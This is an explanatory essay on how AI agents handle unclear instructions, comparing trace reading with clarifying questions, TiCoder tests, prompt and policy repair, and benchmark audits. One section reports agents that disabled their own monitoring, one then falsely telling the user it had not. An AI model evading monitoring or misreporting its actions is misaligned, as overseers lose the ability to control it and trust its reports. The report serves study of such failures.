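Ambiguous request: *m* / |*A*|

Clear request: *m* / |*P*|

If a request has two correct answers, a model that gives only one of them gets half the reward. If a request is clear, the model gets half the reward when it adds an unnecessary alternative to the correct answer. The researchers don't have to write out the readings for training, because the rewards depend only on the answers. But the reward for requests with two correct answers has no penalty for extra answers, so it may encourage the model to list too many.

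On ambiguous database requests, the small trained model found 82% of the correct queries and gave a complete set for 74% of the requests. A model with 235 billion parameters that was only instructed to list readings gave a complete set for 18%, and its reasoning version did so for 12%. The small trained model's share of complete sets fell to 49% on a different collection of database requests that it hadn't trained on.

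The model was worse at leaving out unnecessary readings when it answered questions about a text. Another model judged only 41% of its answers to clear questions to be correct. Someone who asks a simple question and gets three answers, two of them wrong, may soon stop reading the alternatives.

Human judges found that about 90% of the readings given for 60 ambiguous requests supported or explained the answers they came with. This doesn't show that the answers were right, but a wrong answer is easy to reject when it is clearly labelled. Some of the failed readings only paraphrased the request, and one stated only that the question was ambiguous.

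Saparina and Lapata also compared their model with one trained to ask clarifying questions. On questions about a text, their model's answers scored 83.0 for similarity to the correct answers, compared with 75.1 for the other model. This is only weak evidence that listing readings works better than asking, because the two systems used different underlying models and a simulated user answered the clarifying questions.

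The owner might see "41 customers: everyone with a balance" and "23 customers: only those who are late". She might recognise which one she meant from the numbers alone. But her instruction has 16 readings. Saparina and Lapata limit their lists to five and suggest that questions may suit more complicated cases. The agent could instead show the alternatives for each gap separately. It could run both queries without harm, but it would still have to wait for her choice before sending the emails.

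### Test cases to accept or reject

Sometimes a person can judge an example more easily than a general statement. TiCoder, a system for clarifying programming requests, shows the user an input and a possible output, and the user says whether the output is right. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to find the elements that two lists share. The user rejects one test, which establishes that the result shouldn't contain duplicates.

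Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, explain how TiCoder chooses its tests. A model writes several programs for the same request, as well as a set of possible tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. If *p* programs pass a test and *f* fail it, the test's score is

*s* = min(*p*, *f*) / max(*p*, *f*).

A test that splits the programs evenly scores 1, and one on which they all agree scores 0. TiCoder asks the user about the highest-scoring test, then discards the programs that contradict the answer. An even split eliminates half the programs whatever the user says.

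The first paper about TiCoder, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), reports that TiCoder's first test matched the intended behaviour for 61% of the problems in one collection and 73% in another. On average, TiCoder needed fewer than two attempts to find such a test.

Fakhoury and colleagues then had 15 programmers identify the correct program among five suggestions, or say that none was correct. They succeeded 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time when they had first told it whether two tests should pass. In another version of TiCoder, they supplied the expected output themselves and succeeded 64% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than without TiCoder. Both versions considerably reduced the mental load they reported. Part of the benefit probably came from having fewer programs left to check.

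One task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might not have caught the mistake if TiCoder had proposed 3. A wrong answer here makes TiCoder discard every correct program.

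The owner's agent could similarly pick a customer and ask, "This customer's invoice is due next Friday. Should they get the email?" She could answer without knowing anything about database queries. This method has the same weakness as the hemodialysis audit, whose solver produced equally concrete cases. If every version of the query used "balance > 0", the test would score 0 and the agent would never ask her the question.

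### What a short list leaves out

A person can read four assumptions or seven steps in under a minute, so the owner is much more likely to read them than a long trace. The extractor that writes the list has already done the hard part of reading the trace, which is recognising that a phrase such as "a balance above zero" represents a choice. But if the extractor misses a choice, the owner won't find it on the list.

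If an extractor found each gap independently at the rate in Wu's stricter test, it would find all four of the owner's gaps only about 20% of the time. It would probably miss the disputed invoices unless it had the colleague's notes.

An extractor's categories can also limit what it finds. Wu's categories, which include input validation, data formats and performance, suit short programming tasks, but none covers which people a message should reach. A developer who used them for the owner's agent might get an accurate list of technical choices with nothing about due dates.

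Letting the work continue helps only if the user can still change the result. If the agent lists its assumptions after it has sent the emails, the owner learns about the 18 customers too late to leave them out. The agent could instead prepare drafts without interrupting her and attach the list to them. She could then remove those customers, and she would have to respond only once, just before the step she can't undo.

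She would also have to avoid assuming that a tidy list is complete, since Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw false confidence when they displayed assumptions to users. One Pista user trusted it enough that they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking, and considered this a big advantage at work. Checking less would be an advantage if Pista had pointed out everything that mattered, but it also makes a user less likely to notice what Pista left out.

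## Using traces to repair system prompts, policies and test tasks

The owner of the wholesale firm uses her instruction once, and the emails may already have gone out by the time she reads a trace. Developers also write *standing instructions*, which a model follows repeatedly, such as the system prompt that comes before every conversation, a content policy, or the file a coding agent reads to learn how a project works. A developer who finds a gap in one of these after a run can fix it before the next one.

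Suppose the developer of the owner's agent sells it to 200 firms with the line "Every Monday, remind customers who haven't paid" in its system prompt. The agent starts at six in the morning. If it asks what "haven't paid" means, it has to wait until somebody arrives, and each of the 200 firms has to answer separately. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. For unsupervised work, the guide suggests telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them, but to stop before doing anything irreversible. The agent can't take back an email, so the developer does better to define "haven't paid" beforehand.

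The developer also has many traces to learn from. In the data science tests, GPT-5.4 mentioned the unclear target in its traces in 30% of runs. If a model had an independent 30% chance of mentioning a system prompt gap in each trace, ten traces would include at least one mention about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). More traces wouldn't help with a gap like the missing score, which no agent mentioned in its traces.

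### Reading, rewriting and running again

To repair a standing instruction, the developer runs the agent on a range of cases and collects its traces and action logs. For each important phrase, they note how the model restated it or acted on it, and group the runs by interpretation. They then reword any phrase that led to more than one interpretation, or to one they didn't intend, and run the agent again.

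If the agent selects customers with a balance above zero in 35 of 50 runs, and customers whose due date has passed in the other 15, the split shows that the phrase in the instructions has two readings. This holds even if no single trace presents the choice as a decision. Comparing runs works like the Dutch panel of three engineers but costs much less. If all 50 runs use the balance, the developer has to notice the problem without help, as the owner would.

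The developer may not know which reading is right either. One firm may want to remind everybody and another only late payers. If so, no single wording suits all 200 firms, and the agent needs a setting that each firm chooses once.

### Content policies

In October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models that suit this way of working. Companies have usually trained a classifier, a program that sorts content, on thousands of posts labelled by people, so the classifier learns the policy only indirectly, from the labels. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the new models instead take the written policy along with each post and return a decision with their reasoning. The developer can read the reasoning, revise the policy and try again without retraining the model.

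OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use a model to identify posts about cheating. If the policy bans "posts that help players cheat", the model might reason that a post about a glitch is acceptable because the player needs no extra software. The moderators may never have thought about glitches, and after reading this reasoning they can decide whether the policy should cover them.

OpenAI has also published policies for protecting teenagers as prompts that developers can adapt. They cover subjects such as dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods. A developer who adopts one may know little about what its author meant by a phrase, but the model's reasoning about posts from the developer's own site would at least show how the model applies it.

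OpenAI doesn't report how much reading the reasoning improves a policy. It did test how often the model got every label right when applying several policies to the same text. The larger model succeeded 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model from which OpenAI made the larger one. One wrong label makes the whole answer count as wrong, so accuracy on a single policy is probably much higher. Still, many wrong decisions must be the model's own mistakes, and a developer who rewrites the policy after each of them will make it longer without making it clearer.

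OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning may contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model is supposed to interpret. So if the model cites an exception for glitches, the moderators should check whether their policy contains one. An invented exception may mean nothing if it appears once, but if it appears in dozens of traces, the policy probably leaves the matter open and the model keeps filling the gap the same way.

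### Tool descriptions

Agents learn what their tools do from short descriptions that a developer writes once for use in every task. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends testing these descriptions on realistic tasks with checkable results. The developer tells the agent to write its reasoning and feedback before each tool call, then reads them to learn why it did or didn't use a tool. These passages partly substitute for the raw trace, which Anthropic withholds, though the model writes them on request.

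Anthropic also advises developers to read the record of tool calls and results, to catch behaviour that the agent's reasoning doesn't mention. It warns that what agents leave out is often more important than what they include. Its example of analysing tool calls rather than reasoning comes from the launch of Claude's web search tool, when it found that Claude was needlessly adding "2025" to search queries, which made the results worse. A better tool description solved the problem. Adding a year is such a minor choice that a reasoning trace could easily omit it.

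A requirements engineer would recognize much of the advice on wording. Anthropic suggests describing a tool as if to a new colleague, and writing out definitions and query formats that the developer takes for granted. An input called "user_id" is much harder to misread than one called "user", which might mean a name or an email address.

Developers can easily fit the wording too closely to the cases they have read. The wholesale developer might fix the mistakes in 50 traces by adding a sentence about due dates, then find in new cases that the agent no longer reminds customers whose invoices have no due date. To catch this kind of problem, Anthropic set aside some test tasks while revising its tools and used them only to check the result.

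Anthropic also has Claude read batches of transcripts and rewrite the descriptions, and reports that this improved on tools its researchers had written. This makes it practical to review far more traces than a person could read. But when Claude reviews Claude's work, it may find "a balance above zero" as natural as the first agent did. The hemodialysis audit had the same weakness, because all five translations came from one model.

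### Asking the model what went wrong

A developer can also ask the model directly. *Ask the Model Why It Took So Long* (2025), from the coding-agent company Roo Code, describes how Brian Fioca of OpenAI dealt with a slow run. GPT-5 had been searching every file in a codebase before it edited anything. When he asked why, it replied that it had been instructed to look at every file. The instruction had been written for a less thorough model that needed the reminder.

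GPT-5 wrote this explanation afterwards, so it could have picked out a sentence in its instructions that fitted the question, whether or not that sentence had caused the delay. Roo Code says leading reasoning models can explain their behaviour reliably, but it offers no evidence, and it sells a product that lets users ask for such explanations.

The explanation is still useful because a developer can test it by deleting the sentence, running the same tasks several times and counting how many files the model opens. Roo Code doesn't report that anybody did this. If the explanation is wrong, the developer has wasted a few runs. The owner, however, can't send her emails again without the sentence to see what would have happened.

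A prompt can make a model do unnecessary work without affecting the finished code, so a developer who checks only the code would have no reason to question the prompt. Vaughan (2026) summarises an experiment by Weinberger and Hozez with 4,644 runs of seven reasoning models on 24 coding tasks. Prompts that asked for the same change could lead to the same correct code but very different amounts of work. Some wording, such as a request to consider several approaches first, multiplied the cost by up to 7.4 without improving the outcome.

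### Comparing models to find gaps in a specification

Another way to find gaps is to give several models the same text and compare what they do. Specifications of model behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, suit this method because they have to cover almost any request. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested such specifications on a very large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*.

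The researchers started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had models write requests that brought the two values in each pair into conflict. In one request, a user with a board meeting in half an hour wants a paragraph without caveats promising that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs. The researchers then added versions that favoured one value or the other, for a total of over 410,000 requests, and selected a varied subset of about 300,000.

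Twelve models from four companies answered. For each value, Claude 4 Opus scored every response from 0, if it strongly opposed the value, to 6, if it strongly favoured it. Let *s*₁ be the standard deviation of the models' scores for the first value and *s*₂ for the second. The disagreement about a request is then

*D* = max(*s*₁, *s*₂).

Zhang and colleagues counted a *D* of 1.5 or more as high. Twelve models would just reach this threshold if six scored 6 and six scored 3. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

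A disagreement between Claude and Grok may only mean that their makers want different things, so Zhang and colleagues also looked at five OpenAI models, which are all supposed to follow the Model Spec. Three models judged whether the responses complied with it: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the five. All five failed on the same request in 1.1% of 1,000 randomly chosen cases, compared with 5.1% of 1,000 cases where they disagreed strongly. The researchers argue that if five models try quite different responses and none complies, the specification itself may be at fault.

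That is reasonable, but the judges could have been too strict, or all five models could have been wrong. And in about 95% of the requests with strong disagreement, at least one model complied. Disagreement is therefore more useful for choosing which passages to reread than for proving that a passage is defective.

The judges' reasoning is more helpful for rewriting the specification. Each judge explained its reasoning before giving a verdict, and any two of them agreed on only 68% to 77% of the responses. In one request, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and an OpenAI model wrote it. OpenAI's o3 accepted the response because the curriculum contained no falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out two well-established theories made the curriculum inaccurate. Their arguments show that the specification doesn't settle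 whether an omission can count as a factual error. OpenAI could clarify this by adding one sentence or an example.

Some disagreements may be harmless. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges found all the responses compliant. The specification needs another sentence only if OpenAI cares whether its models suggest alternatives.

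Comparing responses also misses problems when the models all respond the same way. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think this conflicts with a principle about presenting views from across the range of opinion, although another principle calls for factual accuracy. The judges found the conflict only by comparing the refusals with the specification.

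### Test tasks with unstated requirements

A benchmark task is also a standing instruction, because every new model receives the same text. Hidden tests determine whether the result is right, and the model usually cannot ask anyone about them.

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from real software repairs. A model receives the original problem report and the code, and its repair has to pass tests that the developers wrote for their own. When OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Despite this review, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in many of them.

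The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found material faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. One task was to change a program that draws diagrams of code. Its tests require a function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

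OpenAI found these tasks because models repeatedly failed them, but it doesn't report using the models' reasoning to find the faults. The only reasoning it quotes is from a task that GPT-5.2 solved, one of 31 it solved that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The task's tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the developers might have added the setting around version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software. This showed that the model had filled the gap in the description from memory. Anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that the description was good enough.

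OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that this time the audit used the models' attempts directly. An automated filter examined the instructions, attempts and tests, and flagged 286 of 731 tasks. Investigator agents then ran tests, read the surrounding code and looked for common failures, partly to separate real omissions from points that a competent programmer could settle by looking at nearby code. After a researcher's final check, this review classed 200 tasks as broken. A separate review by five engineers per task classed 249 as broken.

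OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken and no longer recommends the benchmark. The share could be higher, since the detailed reviews covered only the flagged tasks. OpenAI mentions "failure traces" but doesn't say how much the models' reasoning contributed compared with their code and error messages, so the audit is better evidence for reading whole records than for reading the reasoning in particular.

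The engineers had to form their own judgement from the description, tests and reference solution before they could use the automated analysis. This precaution is sensible given how readily the people checking Magentic-UI accepted an answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

### Instructions taken as permission

In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken their own monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent treated an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to turn off security alerts. The other removed its monitoring so that a program would match the example it was following, then falsely told the user it hadn't.

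Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, so disabling them wasn't simply an oversight. OpenAI could identify the instructions the agents had relied on, but it had no "satisfying explanation" of why they interpreted those instructions so broadly. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company hadn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

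If the first agent was overzealous, its developer could add that a ban on messages doesn't apply to security alerts. If it instead tends to evade monitoring, it may find another sentence to rely on even with that change, and no author can anticipate them all. OpenAI is also making monitoring harder to disable, which should help in either case. The second agent's denial is a good reason to check any later explanation against the action log.

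### Wording tuned to one model

GPT-5's search through every file shows how a system prompt can stay in use after the model it was written for has been replaced. *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to revisit instructions such as "be concise", because GPT-6.2 Astra is already more concise than earlier models. Willison quotes similar advice from OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5, which recommends starting fresh instead of carrying over every old instruction.

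Other companies also adjust their products to each model. Cursor spends weeks adapting the software around a new model to that model's strengths and quirks. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* says the Claude Code team often reconsiders whether it still needs all of its roughly 20 tools. These companies are describing their own practice, and their accounts don't show how often an old instruction fails. But they give the wholesale developer reason to expect that a new model will read some sentence in the system prompt differently, perhaps one that had never caused trouble.

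The developer should try any new wording in a fresh run. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's API discards the model's earlier reasoning if a developer edits earlier messages in a conversation. If the agent then behaves differently, the cause could be the new wording or the lost reasoning.

The cases a developer collects while revising a prompt can stay useful after its wording changes. For example, "A customer whose invoice is due next Friday gets no reminder" is still a useful test for the next model, even if the prompt's sentence about due dates has to be rewritten.

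## Weighing reading against asking

A developer can run the same instruction fifty times and compare the traces, but the owner of the wholesale firm sends her reminders only once. She wants to know whether reading the agent's trace or answering its questions is more likely to reveal that "haven't paid" was unclear about due dates.

No published experiment appears to have compared the two methods on people's own instructions. Felder and colleagues compared ways of displaying a trace with the raw text, but none of their participants answered clarifying questions, and studies of clarifying questions have not included traces. Any comparison therefore has to combine evidence about separate steps and use invented numbers where there are no measurements.

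### The two chains with numbers

Each chance in this table assumes that the earlier steps of the same method have succeeded. The last column gives the method's overall chance of revealing the due dates if that one step never failed.

| Step | Chance | Source of the number | Overall chance if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: the trace states the choice | 90% | Invented | 9% |
| Reading: the display keeps it | 50% | Invented | 16% |
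| Reading: the owner reads it | 30% | Invented | 27% |
| Reading: she recognises it as wrong | 60% | Invented | 13.5% |
| Asking: the agent asks something | 50% | Invented | 27% |
| Asking: the question concerns due dates | 30% | Invented to fit a measured 15% for both steps | 45% |
| Asking: her answer settles the matter | 90% | Invented | 15% |

Reading then reveals the gap 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 8.1% of the time, and asking reveals it 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 13.5% of the time. These results are illustrative and don't come from any study. The measured 15% is the share of key questions that GPT-5.5 asked about incomplete programming problems. The figures for reading have looser support. Half the participants in one Magentic-UI study opened the full trace, and those in another caught 13 of 24 wrong answers.

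Asking's lead over reading is too small to mean anything with numbers like these, so it is more useful to see which steps could reverse it. If a step never failed, the overall chance would be divided by that step's original chance of success, so the weakest step matters most. Reading would be well ahead, at 27%, if the owner read every trace, and slightly ahead if the display always kept the choice. Perfect recognition would only bring the two methods level. But the CONTRA procedure raised GPT-5.5's share of key questions to 37%, which would raise the result for asking to 33%, ahead of reading even if the owner read every trace.

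A question can fail at the second step without being wrong. Li and colleagues describe agents that detect a problem but ask only "Can you provide more details?" That question wouldn't tell the owner which details the agent needs.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Researchers worked on this problem long before language models. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, an assistant that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar without asking, whichever had the highest expected value.

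For the owner's agent, let *p* be the probability that its likeliest reading is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong reading, and *c* the cost of interrupting her. If the agent acts immediately, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks and her answer always settles the matter, the only loss is *c*. So it should ask if

*pL* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*L*.

If her answer settles the matter only with probability *a*, the condition becomes *apL* > *c*.

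Suppose each unjustified reminder costs the firm $10 in goodwill, and interrupting someone to ask a question costs $5. Emailing the 18 customers who aren't late would then cost $180, so the agent should ask whenever the chance that it has misread the instruction is above 5/180, or about 3%. But if the wrong subject line would cost only $2, the agent shouldn't ask about it, even if it is certain to choose badly.

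The cost of an interruption depends on what the owner is doing. *Coordinates* (2013) describes a system that forecasts whether someone is in a meeting and lets them put a price on being interrupted. If an interruption costs the owner $10 in a meeting and $1 otherwise, and there is a 40% chance she is in a meeting, the expected cost is 0.4 × $10 + 0.6 × $1 = $4.60.

Models don't reliably weigh the burden of a question against the risk of a mistake unless someone makes them do so. In a pilot for *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), a study of building with blocks, models asked about almost every underspecified instruction when there was no penalty for questions. The researchers then deducted five points per question, with ten points for a correct structure and minus ten for a wrong one. A wrong structure therefore scores 20 points less than a correct one, so asking a question that settles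 the matter raises the expected score only if the chance of a mistake is above 25%.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has models apply a more general version of the rule. The model lists what the user might want, with probabilities, and simulates the answers to several possible questions. A question's value is how much better the model's best action is expected to turn out with the answer than without it. The model asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, or acts if no question's value exceeds its penalty. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 test conditions.

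By this definition, a fact is worth asking about only if it could change what the agent does. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sweet manufacturer with out-of-date prices in its records. Correcting the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe, so asking about it gains nothing. Correcting the price of maltose does change the recipe. Across 43 planning tasks, four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32% to 41% of similar-sounding facts that didn't, so they were evidently not very good at telling the two apart.

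Training can help a model choose better questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed details from full descriptions of images and rewarded a small model for recovering them by asking a simulated user. They then tested the model with 76 people, who wrote their own requests and decided when to stop answering. Compared with the untrained model, the trained one asked fewer questions, took less time and produced images closer to the reference images. This is encouraging because real people answered the questions, though they were describing a picture rather than delegating a task of their own.

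In theory, information can't make a decision worse if we ignore what it takes to get it. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) calls this a well-known result for perfect information. In practice, a model may handle the answer badly. In *Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned a simulated developer and passed a clarified description to a second model, which turned it into a formal specification. With GPT-5.6 as the second model, the success rate on 189 tasks rose by up to 6.3 percentage points. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both jobs, it solved fewer tasks than it did without asking questions.

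The rule also can't make an agent ask about a gap it hasn't noticed, because the agent would set *p* near zero and act, however large the loss.

### Reading costs time on every task

The owner can't know in advance which traces contain a bad assumption, so she has to read them all to be sure of catching it. Questions take her time only when the agent asks them, but she also has to answer questions about instructions that were already clear.

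Suppose she gives the agent 100 tasks, and it misreads a harmful gap in five of them. With the earlier numbers, reading every trace would reveal 27% of these gaps, or 1.35 on average. An agent that asked one question on every task would reveal the same number. At three minutes per trace, reading takes her 300 minutes. Answering takes 100 minutes if she spends one minute on each question, but 500 if she needs five minutes to answer and get back to what she was doing.

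A more selective agent would reveal far more gaps per question. Suppose it asks on half of the tasks with gaps and on 8% of the others, which was the highest rate of unnecessary questions under the strict prompt in the data science tests. It would ask about ten questions and reveal 0.68 gaps on average, which is half as many gaps with a tenth of the interruptions.

The owner can also choose which traces to read. Reading one pays if the chance of a harmful misreading, times the chance that she would catch it, times the loss, exceeds the cost of her time. With a 5% chance of a harmful misreading, a 27% chance of catching it, and a $180 loss, reading saves an average of $2.43, while three minutes of her time at $30 an hour costs $1.50. At those rates, it would be sensible to read the trace before a mass email and skip it for a task whose mistakes cost less than about $110.

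### Which gaps each method can reach

Whether a method works on a particular gap depends on whether the agent noticed it and whether the owner already knows what she wants.

| | The owner knows what she wants | The owner hasn't decided |
|---|---|---|
| The agent notices the choice | A question can settle it, and the trace may name it | A question may get an answer she makes up on the spot |
| The agent chooses without noticing | No question comes, but the trace may expose the choice | The choice may not look wrong to her in the trace |
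| The agent never states an assumption | Neither method helps | Neither method helps |

The part payments belong in the top row, on the left if the firm has a rule about them and on the right if the owner has never considered them. The due dates are in the middle row on the left, and the tone of the email is on the right. The disputed invoices are in the bottom row.

The middle row may describe the most common case. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from research questions and gave the edited questions to three agents that search for sources and write reports. A model sorted the agents' traces and answers by whether they asked for clarification, stated an assumption or showed no awareness that anything was missing. Showing no awareness was the most common result in 34 of the 36 combinations of agent, test set and type of missing detail. Even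 when the researchers removed every kind of detail at once, agents asked for clarification in at most 18% of runs.

In one case, the original question was about using an inhaled drug to control bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, the agent wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood. A surgeon would see the mistake in the report, and could probably have seen it earlier in the agent's searches. Wen and colleagues found that when details were missing, more of the agents' search terms came from neither the user's question nor anything the agents had found. They suggest that such terms could be used to detect missing information, which would spare people some of the reading.

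But one of their results weakens the case for reading. In three of the four conditions, answers lost more quality when the agent had stated an assumption than when it had noticed nothing. They suggest that agents may overlook mainly the milder gaps, where the obvious guess is good enough. If so, many of the gaps that only a trace can reveal may not bother the user.

The same study offers rare evidence on people's own instructions. Three junior researchers used one of the agents for their own work over two weeks, and rewrote their question whenever the response didn't match what they expected. In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final questions, the final question included information missing from the first. So people do find gaps in their instructions by reading the responses. But these participants had been asked to check the responses carefully, and they checked only the responses, not the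 traces.

### Before and after the emails go out

Gulati and colleagues express the importance of timing as a limit on what an answer can be worth. Let *V*(*t*) be the value of receiving the missing information at time *t*, and *C*(*t*) the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on it. Then

*V*(*t*) ≤ *V*(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*)).

The formula assumes that the agent can't undo those actions. This is true of a sent email but not of a database query, so the owner's answer keeps its full value until the first reminder goes out.

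Information about the goal loses value fastest as a task goes on. In one set of tool-use tasks, agents succeeded 78% of the time if they received it a tenth of the way through, 50% if they received it three tenths of the way through, and 40% if they never did. Agents asked much later when they chose the timing themselves. In a separate test on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through.

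A trace has the same deadline, but nothing makes the agent wait while the owner reads.

An agent may do better to act first when mistakes are easy to reverse. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compares asking now with acting and letting the user correct the result. When corrections were possible, it asked fewer questions, and the combined number of questions and corrections also fell. Agents without this calculation didn't adapt this way.

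Those users were simulated, and real people's corrections can be less helpful. Tang, Fan and colleagues had 19 people play an operator who knew facts that the planning agent lacked. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. The participants were told to answer only questions about specific things, which may have made them less forthcoming. Even so, the share of plans that couldn't be carried out fell from 33% to 8% after at most two revisions.

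This gives the owner another reason to have the agent stop at drafts, as long as she checks the list of recipients.

### How questions affect later reading

If the two methods worked independently, the earlier numbers imply that using both would reveal the due dates 20.5% of the time (1 − 0.919 × 0.865). But answering questions seems to make people read less carefully afterwards.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence and is the closest experiment so far to a direct comparison. Its 180 participants faced everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Each task had three fixed requirements, such as installation within a week, and left three preferences open, such as whether the participant would install the lock personally. Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before seeing the assistant's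 recommendation, and the other half saw it straight away. Everyone judged three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement.

| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the assistant understood their needs (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |

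People who had answered questions also felt less need to double-check, although they didn't report trusting the assistant significantly more. Some of the difference may be reasonable, because the recommendations they received followed the preferences they had just given and so needed fewer changes. But that doesn't explain why they accepted more of the faulty recommendations, which broke requirements they could see in the task description.

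The participants were reading recommendations rather than traces, and the researchers had written the tasks. In Zheng and colleagues' statistical model, questions cut review time by 23%. If a question cut the owner's 30% chance of reading the trace by the same proportion, the combined figure would fall only from 20.5% to about 19%, so asking would still be worthwhile when the question is about the right gap. But if the question were about the subject line, she would be less likely to read the trace and would learn nothing about the due dates from the question.

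The effect was strongest when the fault lay in a part of the decision that participants had answered a question about. They accepted 60% of these recommendations, compared with 43% when the fault lay elsewhere. So if the agent asks the owner whether to email only late payers and she says yes, she may check the list of recipients least carefully, and it still includes the two customers whose goods arrived damaged.
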